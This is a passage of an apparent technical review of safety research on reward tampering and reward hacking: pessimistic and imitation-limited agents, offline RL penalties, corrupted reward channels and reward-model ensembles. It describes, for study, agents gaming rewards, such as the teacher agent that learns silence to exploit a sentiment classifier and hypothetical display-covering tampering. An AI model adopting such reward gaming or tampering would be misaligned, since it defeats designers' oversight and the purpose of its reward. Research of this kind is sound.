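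This safety may end as the learner improves. If the true environment is a proximal model, then $\mu_E$ is that model with a clause added, so $\mu_E$ takes more code. A learner that gradually became able to represent longer programs would therefore acquire the proximal model first. Until it also acquired $\mu_E$, it would have a model in which tampering might increase its reward but lack the one that makes a pessimist refuse, so only a distal model could deter it. Real networks do not learn programs strictly in order of length, so this sequence is a concern rather than a prediction. But the model that Højmark and colleagues studied followed its grader more closely later in training, which suggests that early indifference to reward need not last.

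### The same models in an agent held close to an average

The model $\mu_E$ protects the pessimistic agent because a rare model counts as much as a common one in a minimum. Models of the same kind have the opposite effect on the reward-seeker in Cohen and colleagues' paper, which only has to stay within a set distance of a Bayesian imitator's predictions. The imitator averages over models to predict what trusted people would do.

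The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for the action divided by the imitator's. If the agent is certain to take an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence is 10 bits, or 6.9 nats if the logarithm is natural. If the agent has any chance of taking an action to which the imitator gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

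This measure is a sensible choice because Cohen and colleagues prove that an alternative, total variation distance, behaves much worse. An agent limited by total variation distance increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if it must stay close to a perfect copy of the trusted person.

An agent can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the people. Suppose people never cover the display, but the imitator gives covering it a probability of 1% because it can't rule that out. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

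Theorem 1 shows how much an agent can gain from this uncertainty. Suppose an unprecedented event $E$ has just occurred, and let $v$ be any value below the highest achievable. Then some policy is worth more than $v$ and has a total divergence from the imitator, in bits, of at most

$$\Delta = d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi).$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $\xi$ is the probability that the Bayesian average gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If utility is total reward, $K(U)$ is very small.

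The proof takes any model of the trusted people and adds an instruction that, once $E$ has happened, switches it to a policy worth more than $v$. This adds at most $\Delta$ bits of code, so until $E$ happens, the modified model keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Since this holds for every model, the imitator assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the reward-seeking policy. Raising that probability to 1 takes at most $\Delta$ bits.

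If $\Delta$ is 60, the agent uses about 42 nats of its allowance, and it does so only once, whether it goes on to act for a thousand steps or a million. A limit of 0.001 nats per step seems strict, but it adds up to 100 nats over 100,000 steps, and the agent can save all of it until a suitable event occurs.

Approximate inference therefore affects the two agents in opposite ways. When an imitator loses its rare models, the reward-seeker has less to exploit, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who want such a safeguard should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation. A pessimistic agent that loses its rare models also loses its protection. Under the minimum, a model with a weight of $2^{-20}$ can rule out an action, but under the average it only imposes a penalty of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, for taking the action.

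### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral played the student. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (word fragments). Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

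Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. When the researchers tried this, the agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. They instead built a network whose total divergence could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with the larger limit and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

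With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the allowance. The agent also changed from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it established the pattern less reliably, but used nearly all of its allowance trying.

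An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent always behave in a way that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral itself.

They also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the allowance, which halves the average divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with an allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, whereas it should have become rarer if a lower average made the agent more like Mixtral.

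GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had been under less pressure to earn reward:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

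This is good evidence that an agent can use a small allowance to lock a predictive model into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It is weaker evidence for the full theorem, because Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event. The theorem also relies on reward-maximizing policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this part, and silence is simple for other reasons. The agent also exploited how the classifier scores empty text, without tampering with its reward channel.

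### An imitator that takes the minimum

Their remedy is to put pessimism into the imitator. They use the agent from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which keeps a set of its most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, suppose the set contains two models:

| Action | First model | Second model | Pessimistic imitator |
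|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clean the lens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cover the display | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The imitator's action probabilities sum to 0.8, and it asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If it averaged the two models, covering the display would have a substantial probability, which a reward-seeker could amplify. Taking the minimum makes that probability zero, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the demonstrator doing it.

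Cohen and colleagues sum up this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Theorem 4 shows why it helps. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so any limit designers set on divergence from the imitator also holds for the demonstrator. If that limit is finite, the agent can never do what the demonstrator would never do.

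The remedy is less demanding of approximate inference than Theorem 11, because the set must include the true model but need not include a version of it with a clause about $E$. If the true model's weight is $2^{-10}$, a sample of about 3,100 models has a 95% chance of including it, compared with 3.2 billion for $\mu_E$ in the earlier example. In practice the remedy would need a larger sample than this, because $2^{-10}$ is an unrealistically high weight for an exact model of a human being. A nearly correct model may not be enough, because it could give a small positive probability to something the person would never do.

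The agent must also be able to stop and ask, because if the models in the set disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and no policy stays within any finite limit. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over the imitator's lifetime, but that still permits a lot of asking. For instance, if the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

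Cohen and colleagues describe their imitator as intractable and have not tested it. They do not know how to approximate it with a practical method, and they hope their results will motivate a major industry effort to find one.

### Whether training can produce the caution

Designers might train a network to act cautiously under uncertainty instead of computing a minimum. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Many people avoid ambiguous bets in a way that no single guess about the odds can explain. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) set out to train agents with the same aversion.

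They first trained an ensemble of agents on familiar tasks. The agents agreed on these tasks but tended to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The researchers then trained a top-level policy that saw the ensemble's estimates of each action's value, but not the situation itself. This policy practised on familiar tasks and on some that were new to the ensemble, so it could learn what disagreement usually led to.

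In one set of experiments, the agent chose between two urns of ten marbles each. The ensemble was trained on white, green and red marbles, which gave rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The top-level policy was also trained on blue marbles, and the test used yellow marbles, which were new to both. In another experiment, the agent collected marbles on a grid, and the new colour was grey. The agent became averse to ambiguity if blue marbles had reduced its reward in training, and sought ambiguity if they had increased it.

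So training can produce ambiguity aversion, at least in small problems. This has a serious drawback as a guard for the reward channel, because the agent's attitude depends on how much reward unfamiliar things have brought in the past, and a covered display does bring reward. An agent that tried covering it and received a reward of 1 could learn to treat disagreement within the ensemble as a sign of high reward. The method also needs the ensemble to disagree about the covered display, which is doubtful if all its members learned from the same uneventful data.

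Grau-Moya and colleagues warn of another failure. If the top-level policy can also see the situation, it may learn to recognize blue marbles directly and ignore the ensemble. It would then behave well in training and have no useful response to yellow marbles. In the urn experiments, they reduced the risk by giving the policy only the mean and spread of the ensemble's estimates.

### A large penalty in place of the minimum

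In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain caution from an ordinary Bayesian average. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

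Suppose that $2^{-20}$ of the total weight is on models in which $E$ brings a reward of $-L$ forever. If $L$ is above about 2.1 million, these models pull the average value of causing $E$ below −1, however much reward the other models predict. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough $L$, the agent never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor does. This guarantee holds with certainty and does not depend on the weight of the true environment, because the proof counts such models together instead of relying on a single $\mu_E$.

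It also holds up better after harmless precedents. One occurrence of $E$ followed by a positive reward refutes $\mu_E$, but the new agent still considers models in which the second or the tenth occurrence leads to disaster. With $L$ about 1,000 times the minimum for a given event, the agent can't be the one to cause that event until roughly the 37th time it happens.

The agent also has a guaranteed rate of learning, which the 2020 agent lacks. It eventually does about as well as its best mentor on all but a shrinking fraction of steps. In exchange, it may have to defer many times. With $L$ at 2.1 million, a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of $2^{-10}$ on the true environment, the bound on the expected number of safety interventions is about 1.5 billion.

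No computer can run this agent exactly either, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations and experiments to future work. They suggest that neural networks may already favour simple explanations strongly enough for existing methods to be adapted. But an agent that uses an average instead of the minimum still has to represent rare models. The real rewards never include $-L$, so a network trained only on them gets no example of the penalty. An agent that sampled a million models would have a 39% chance of drawing none in which $E$ brings disaster, and it would then expect no disaster from the covered display.

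## What offline reinforcement learning shows

No computer can run the pessimistic agent exactly, but researchers have built cruder pessimistic algorithms for offline reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, such as a hospital's treatment records or a log of human driving, and does not act in the environment during training. The usual danger is that the program misjudges actions that the dataset hardly covers. Whether the same pessimism would also limit reward tampering depends on what the dataset contains.

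### Why a fixed dataset misleads a naive learner

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the mistake using a single choice among several actions. A naive learner averages the recorded rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an average over $N$ of them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose the dataset holds 10,000 records of an action whose true average is 0.5, and one record each of 100 actions whose true average is 0. The estimate for the first action will be very close to 0.5, but the highest of the 100 single rewards will typically be about 2.5, so the learner picks an action whose true average is 0.

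An online agent that overrates an action will try it, receive less reward than it expected and correct its estimate. An offline learner can't collect new data, so its overestimates go uncorrected. The optimism that helps an online agent explore therefore hurts an offline learner, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Actions that never appear in the dataset cause more trouble. A neural network still assigns them values, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no training signal corrects values that are too high. In tasks with many steps, the error spreads because the learner judges each action partly by the best value that seems available afterwards.

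A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated reward, and the penalty is larger for actions with less data. With a penalty of $4/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records for the action, the good action in the example scores 0.46. An action with a single record would need a recorded reward above 4.46 to beat it, and the chance that any of the 100 such actions has a reward that high is about 1 in 2,400.

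### A bound that depends on the best policy

Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks of $H$ steps with a method called pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the last step. At each step $t$, it estimates the value of every action in every state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_t$, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than $\Gamma_t$. If $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the best one, then

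$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The sum runs over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. In the proof, the learned policy's penalized score is no higher than its true value and no lower than the best policy's penalized score. The best policy's penalized score can fall below its true value by at most $2\Gamma_t$ per step, because the estimate may be too low by up to $\Gamma_t$ and the penalty subtracts another $\Gamma_t$.

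In a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, an uncertainty $\Gamma_t$ of 0.01 at every step of the best path limits the loss to 0.2 out of a possible 10. If the best policy needs an action that the dataset lacks, $\Gamma_t$ can be as large as all the reward still to come, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee. The bound does not depend on how well the dataset covers bad policies. For a class of environments with a simple linear structure, Jin and colleagues show that the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ when $K$ recorded runs cover the best path well, so quadrupling the runs halves it. They also prove that no offline method could do much better in that class.

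The theorem assumes almost nothing about the dataset except that it comes from the environment in which the policy will act, so the recorded rewards must come from the same process that defines success in the theorem.

### Three ways to build in the penalty

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) trains a network on the dataset to predict what each action leads to. A detector then marks every state-action pair for which it can't guarantee that the network's prediction is accurate. In the model, every marked pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is very low. The agent then plans in this altered model.

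HALT has the same role as $\mu_E$, the model in which reward stops permanently after an unprecedented event. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches $\mu_E$ more closely, because it uses a final state that gives exactly zero reward. But MOReL handles all unfamiliar actions within the single model it plans with, so it doesn't need a β as high as 0.99999999999.

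Because the method is so simple, it depends entirely on the detector. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version marks an action as unfamiliar when the networks in an ensemble disagree about its result, so it misses any error that they share. The theory also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so MOReL is pessimistic about where an action leads but not about how much reward the outcome earns. If it could predict accurately where a sheet of paper would end up, it would treat covering the display with it as familiar, even if nobody knew whether this would earn reward.

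Kidambi and colleagues bound how much reward a pessimistic agent can lose, based on how soon the best policy would need an unfamiliar action. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a model that is accurate elsewhere, the agent loses at most about 1.3% of the highest possible total reward if the best policy first needs such an action after 500 steps. If the best policy needs one after ten steps, the bound rules out almost no loss.

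Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a softer penalty. Their learner plans with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the error in the model's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is never below the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalized total is a lower bound on its true total. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate $u$ from the variance that the networks predict, which carries no such guarantee. They see an advantage in the softer penalty, because the agent can take a few risky actions and return to familiar ground, whereas MOReL treats the first such action as the end. The approach has since moved beyond simulation: *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots.

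A soft penalty is less suitable for guarding the reward channel. Suppose the model predicts that covering the display with paper for 1,000 steps will earn 200 more than ordinary work. A single penalty of 5 when the agent puts up the paper will not deter it. The penalty has to recur at more than 0.2 per step while the display is covered. But during that time the camera sends the same image at every step, so the future may be easy for the network to predict and the penalty may shrink.

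Cohen recommends a different method, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, designed. RAMBO keeps the rule of planning for the worst world model, and trains a network to be that model. After fitting the network to the dataset, it alternates between two steps:

1. It improves the policy on short imagined runs inside the model.
2. It adjusts the model so that the policy earns less, while the model still predicts the dataset well.

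Where the dataset has no records, nothing counteracts the second adjustment, so the model becomes adversarial there. The network predicts rewards as well as states, so it could come to predict that the agent earns no reward when the display is covered. Rigter and colleagues contrast this approach with MOPO and MOReL, which only change the reward for uncertain actions.

In its ideal form, RAMBO's rule is more pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter's, because it considers every model in its class that fits the recorded data closely enough and doesn't give complicated models less prior weight. The working algorithm loses much of this pessimism. It searches for the worst model by making small adjustments to one ensemble, using simulated runs of only two or five steps and a learned estimate for everything after that, so it may never find a model in which tampering ends all reward.

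### What the penalty earns and what it costs

Rigter and colleagues compared these methods in 2022 on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Twelve of the datasets come from simulated robots that hop, walk or run, and six come from a simulated robot in a maze. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

| Method | Total for 12 locomotion datasets | Total for 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
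| RAMBO | 826 | 67 |
| RAMBO without the hostile adjustment | 694 | 46 |
| MOReL | 773 | 0 |
| MOPO | 413 | 0 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 301 | 120 |

Pessimism helped, but RAMBO kept 84% of its locomotion score without it, and on some datasets it did best with no hostile adjustment. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings in the environment for each dataset and chose the best. When they chose using only the offline training, the locomotion total fell to 786. In the mazes, simple copying beat all three pessimistic methods, and IQL, which builds no world model, scored 378.

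These figures are now out of date, and newer work has questioned whether offline learners need deliberate pessimism. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) built a learner that maximizes its average reward over an ensemble of world models and subtracts no penalty. Across 33 datasets, it performed on par with the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage.

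Ni and colleagues control overestimation by imagining much longer runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. A learner adds the rewards in an imagined run to an estimate of the rewards that would follow, and this estimate is the part most prone to inflation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate carries 95% of its full weight after five steps but only 8% after 256. The learner uses disagreement within the ensemble only to decide when to cut an imagined run short.

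A slot machine with two arms illustrates the disadvantage of pessimism. The dataset contains only pulls of one arm, which pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic learner pulls that arm for all 100 turns and earns about 50, even if the other arm would pay 90% of the time. A learner without a pessimism penalty tries the unknown arm for a while and then keeps to whichever is better. Its loss when the unknown arm is worse is small compared with its gain when that arm is better.

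More pessimism does not always worsen performance in new situations. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies a simulated arm that reaches for targets, a task that stays the same if the whole scene rotates. If the dataset covers only some directions, a learner penalizes the others, although the solution there is a rotated copy of one it knows. The paper proves that mild pessimism that differs between directions can generalize worse than heavy pessimism that treats them alike. The same reasoning applies to the reward channel, because a penalty influences a choice only if it differs between the options. An equal penalty on ordinary work and on covering the display would not change the agent's preference.

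### When the dataset records tampering

A pessimistic learner will probably penalize covering the display if nobody covered it while the dataset was being compiled. But if somebody did, and the reward was 1 each time, the learner has evidence in favour of tampering.

Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 steps of ordinary work at a reward of 0.8, and the learner subtracts $1/\sqrt{N}$ from the average reward of an action with $N$ records. Ordinary work then scores 0.790.

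| Recorded steps with the display covered | Score for covering | What the learner picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | work |
| 10 | 0.684 | work |
| 23 | 0.791 | cover the display |
| 100 | 0.900 | cover the display |

Doubling the penalty raises the threshold from 23 recorded steps to 83. If the dataset had as many steps with the display covered as working steps, the penalties would cancel, and no amount of pessimism would help. By the standard of Jin and colleagues' theorem, the learner that covers the display has succeeded, because the best policy is the one that earns the most recorded reward, and that policy is well represented in the dataset.

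*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the gap between intended, or true, reward and observed reward with a corruption function, which maps each state's true reward to the reward the agent observes. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward while its true reward is low.

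"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that without some assumption about which corruptions are possible, every policy can do very badly. Each environment has a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore acts the same way in both, and its true rewards over $t$ steps add up to $t$ across the pair. So any policy, including a pessimistic one, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. A household robot may suspect that the reward it observes in the shower is false, but it has equal grounds to suspect the reward it observes from baking cakes.

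An agent can do badly even when the problem is simplified. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states and no traps, in which high true rewards are common. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose nearly all the available reward, and so can one that aims at true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 per step in the long run.

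The problem arises because the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, where the corruption also acts. It therefore gets no evidence against a high observed reward in a corrupt state. The proposed remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance from a person's later evaluation or a supervisor's actions. If at most $q$ states corrupt what the agent observes there, it can use a majority vote to find the true reward of any state that it can assess from more than $2q$ others. One viewpoint that the designers know to be reliable is also enough. For the camera dataset, this would mean scoring each recorded step from evidence other than the camera's own image, because pessimism can make up for missing records but can't correct wrong ones.

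### A policy that can't use the result

Part of an offline learner's safety comes from its inability to use the result of a test, rather than from pessimism. The tampering experiment is worthwhile because the agent can act on the result for the rest of its life. Suppose the agent in the 1,000-step example has finished training, and its policy has no memory of earlier steps. If it covers the display once, it goes back to work whatever happens. Its total reward is 799.2 if the distal model is true and 800.2 if the proximal model is true, compared with 800 if it never tests.

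An agent that can no longer use the test's result stands to gain 0.2 or lose 0.8, so even an expected-reward maximizer would need a weight above 80% on the proximal model to make the test worthwhile. When the agent could use the result, a weight of 0.4% was enough. Covering the display throughout would also require a weight above 80%. A learner like this has no motive to investigate its reward channel, even though it averages over its world models without any pessimism.

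Training offline does not guarantee this protection. In Ni and colleagues' slot machine example, the learner never touches the real machine during training, yet it tries the unknown arm once deployed. Its policy depends on the rewards received so far, so it can experiment and adapt without further training. In the 1,000-step example, a policy with such a memory would again have a break-even weight of about 0.4%. To remove the incentive, designers would have to stop both the training and the policy's use of what it observes about its reward.

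The protection also ends if learning resumes. Suppose the designers retrain the agent every month on its own records, and a fault sometimes makes the camera report a 1. Once the dataset holds enough records of the fault, a pessimistic learner may begin to cause it on purpose.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution in offline training can make later learning worse. They trained a language model offline at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training held it to its original behaviour, then let each version learn online from an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146. The evidence is weak because they tested only three settings, and the gap between measured and true reward that should reveal hacking was negative for most of the run. They attribute the result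 to conservatism narrowing the range of the model's outputs, but the three versions started with almost the same range.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also make a learner less sensitive to its reward, which would be useful if the reward were corrupt. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on datasets whose true rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They used five learning methods, 15 D4RL datasets of simulated robots, and 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

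On several datasets of a hopping robot, agents trained with the wrong rewards hopped well and stayed upright longer than agents that copied the recorded actions. A few did better than agents trained with the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to a survival instinct, meaning that a pessimistic agent avoids actions that would take it outside the dataset, immediately or later. The recordings stop when the robot falls, so the agent has to keep hopping to stay within the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes its given reward subject to staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the choice of reward has little effect on how well the learner performs.

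The effect disappeared when the dataset offered several ways to survive. All recordings of a running robot called HalfCheetah last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. Learners trained on these recordings with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recorded behavior. In one dataset, the surviving runs scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 100, and performance fell as the rewards became less accurate. More varied data, which researchers usually want, made the learners depend more on a correct reward.

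This means that a pessimistic agent with a camera could learn to work honestly from a dataset of only honest work, even if the reward were wrong. If the dataset also contains long stretches with the display covered, the agent can tamper while staying within the data, and whether it does depends on the reward. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset can also be biased against what its users want, in which case even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. For example, if operators stopped recording whenever the reported number was low, runs with a covered display would be the longest, and the survival instinct would favour tampering.

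Designers can use the same effect by editing the dataset. Li and colleagues deleted every step that had a safety cost from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. The learners performed comparably to the best specialized methods, and their safety costs were generally low, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle. Deleting every step with a covered display would similarly make a well-supported action unfamiliar, but somebody would first have to identify those steps and could not do so from the rewards alone.

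### Caution about the reward itself

MOReL and MOPO are pessimistic mainly about where actions lead. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that is pessimistic about which actions earn reward, which is closer to the question of the reward channel. The researchers trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, naming it wrongly earned 0, and an eleventh action always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothes or letters, for which it had never received any reward, and counted how often it chose the eleventh action, which nobody had labelled as safe.

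The agent used an ensemble of 2,000 networks, each trained to predict rewards. The most cautious version repeatedly drew 20 networks at random and improved its policy using the one that predicted the least reward. For a picture of a boot, some networks might predict a high reward for answering "5" and others no reward, but nearly all would predict 0.25 for the eleventh action. An agent that followed a single network's predictions chose the eleventh action for less than 2% of the clothes.

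| Pictures | Policy trained for all the pictures together | Policy trained for each picture separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% at most | 68% |

The figures measure how often the cautious agent chose the eleventh action. It chose this action much more often when it prepared for one picture at a time, because the worst network for the whole collection is not necessarily the worst for a particular boot. Many of the letters it still tried to name look like digits, such as "o" and "s". Caution did little harm on familiar images, where all versions of the agent named at least 96.9% of the digits correctly and the most cautious ones chose the eleventh action less than 2% of the time.

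When the researchers made the rewards slightly noisy and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, taking the minimum no longer made the agent cautious, because the networks had not learned that the eleventh action reliably gave a reward of 0.25. A pessimistic agent needs experience of a safe option, such as ordinary work in the 1,000-step example, before it will prefer that option.

The researchers also built a small driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but appeared on the road afterwards. Cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Both results come from small problems in which the agent knew exactly where each action would lead. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say their method needs further work before it can handle uncertainty about the effects of actions too.

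None of these experiments gives a pessimistic agent a real chance to tamper. In the robot benchmarks, the simulator computes the reward where no action can reach it, and nothing the agent does to a picture of a boot changes the rewards in the digit task. A direct test would need a reward channel within the agent's reach and a history of ordinary work that fits both the distal and the proximal model. It would also need to compare agents with and without pessimism, all of which can remember their rewards. An agent without that memory might leave the channel alone simply because it could not use what it learned by testing it.

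## What language-model experiments show about pessimistic reward estimates

People can't score every output while a language model is being tuned, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict the scores people would give. They then tune the language model using these estimates as the reward. The language model can learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. Several research groups have tried to prevent this form of reward hacking by making the reward estimates pessimistic.

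### From preferences to a score

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with a label saying which output a person preferred. The reward model gives each output a number $r$. The usual assumption is that people prefer the first output with probability

$$\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

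Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ outputs and a program returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output and $\pi_0$ is the model before tuning. The second term penalizes the same KL divergence that Cohen and colleagues capped in their Mixtral experiment. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this penalty does nothing to correct the reward model's errors. It also holds the language model back when moving away from $\pi_0$ would be a real improvement.

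### Where the minimum is taken

Suppose the designers train five reward models instead of one. Four of them give output A a score of 0.8 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give output B a score of 0.66. The choice between A and B depends on how the designers combine the scores:

| Rule | Output A | Output B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.66 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.651 | 0.66 | B |
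| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.66 | B |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward as a probability distribution and replace it with

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

This approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the lowest score as $\tau$ approaches zero. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance. For output A, the formula gives 0.65 at $\tau=1$ and 0.36 at $\tau=0.1$.

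Taking the minimum requires scores on a common scale, but ordinary training doesn't provide one. Only differences between scores matter in training, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. If one of the five reward models happened to score every response 10 points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum, and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

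This is a narrower kind of pessimism than Cohen and Hutter's. Their agent takes a policy's lowest total reward across plausible world models, whereas an ensemble takes the lowest score for each output separately. Suppose one reward model gives a policy's outputs 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, and a second does the reverse. The policy averages 0.6 under both, but the average of its lowest scores is 0.3. The ensemble is more pessimistic in this respect, but its members only score finished outputs. They don't predict what will happen next, so none can serve as the world model $\mu_E$, in which reward stops forever after some event.

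### Ensembles and shared errors

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), an early study, used a network with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. That network's preferences were the training data for much smaller reward models, and its scores counted as the true reward. The main ensembles had five members of 44 million parameters each, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

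The researchers scored up to 12,500 outputs with an ensemble of reward models and chose the best one. When they used the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracted a penalty for variance, the true reward never began to fall. Using the mean score also prevented a decline with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. The ensembles improved on single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the decline in true reward, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

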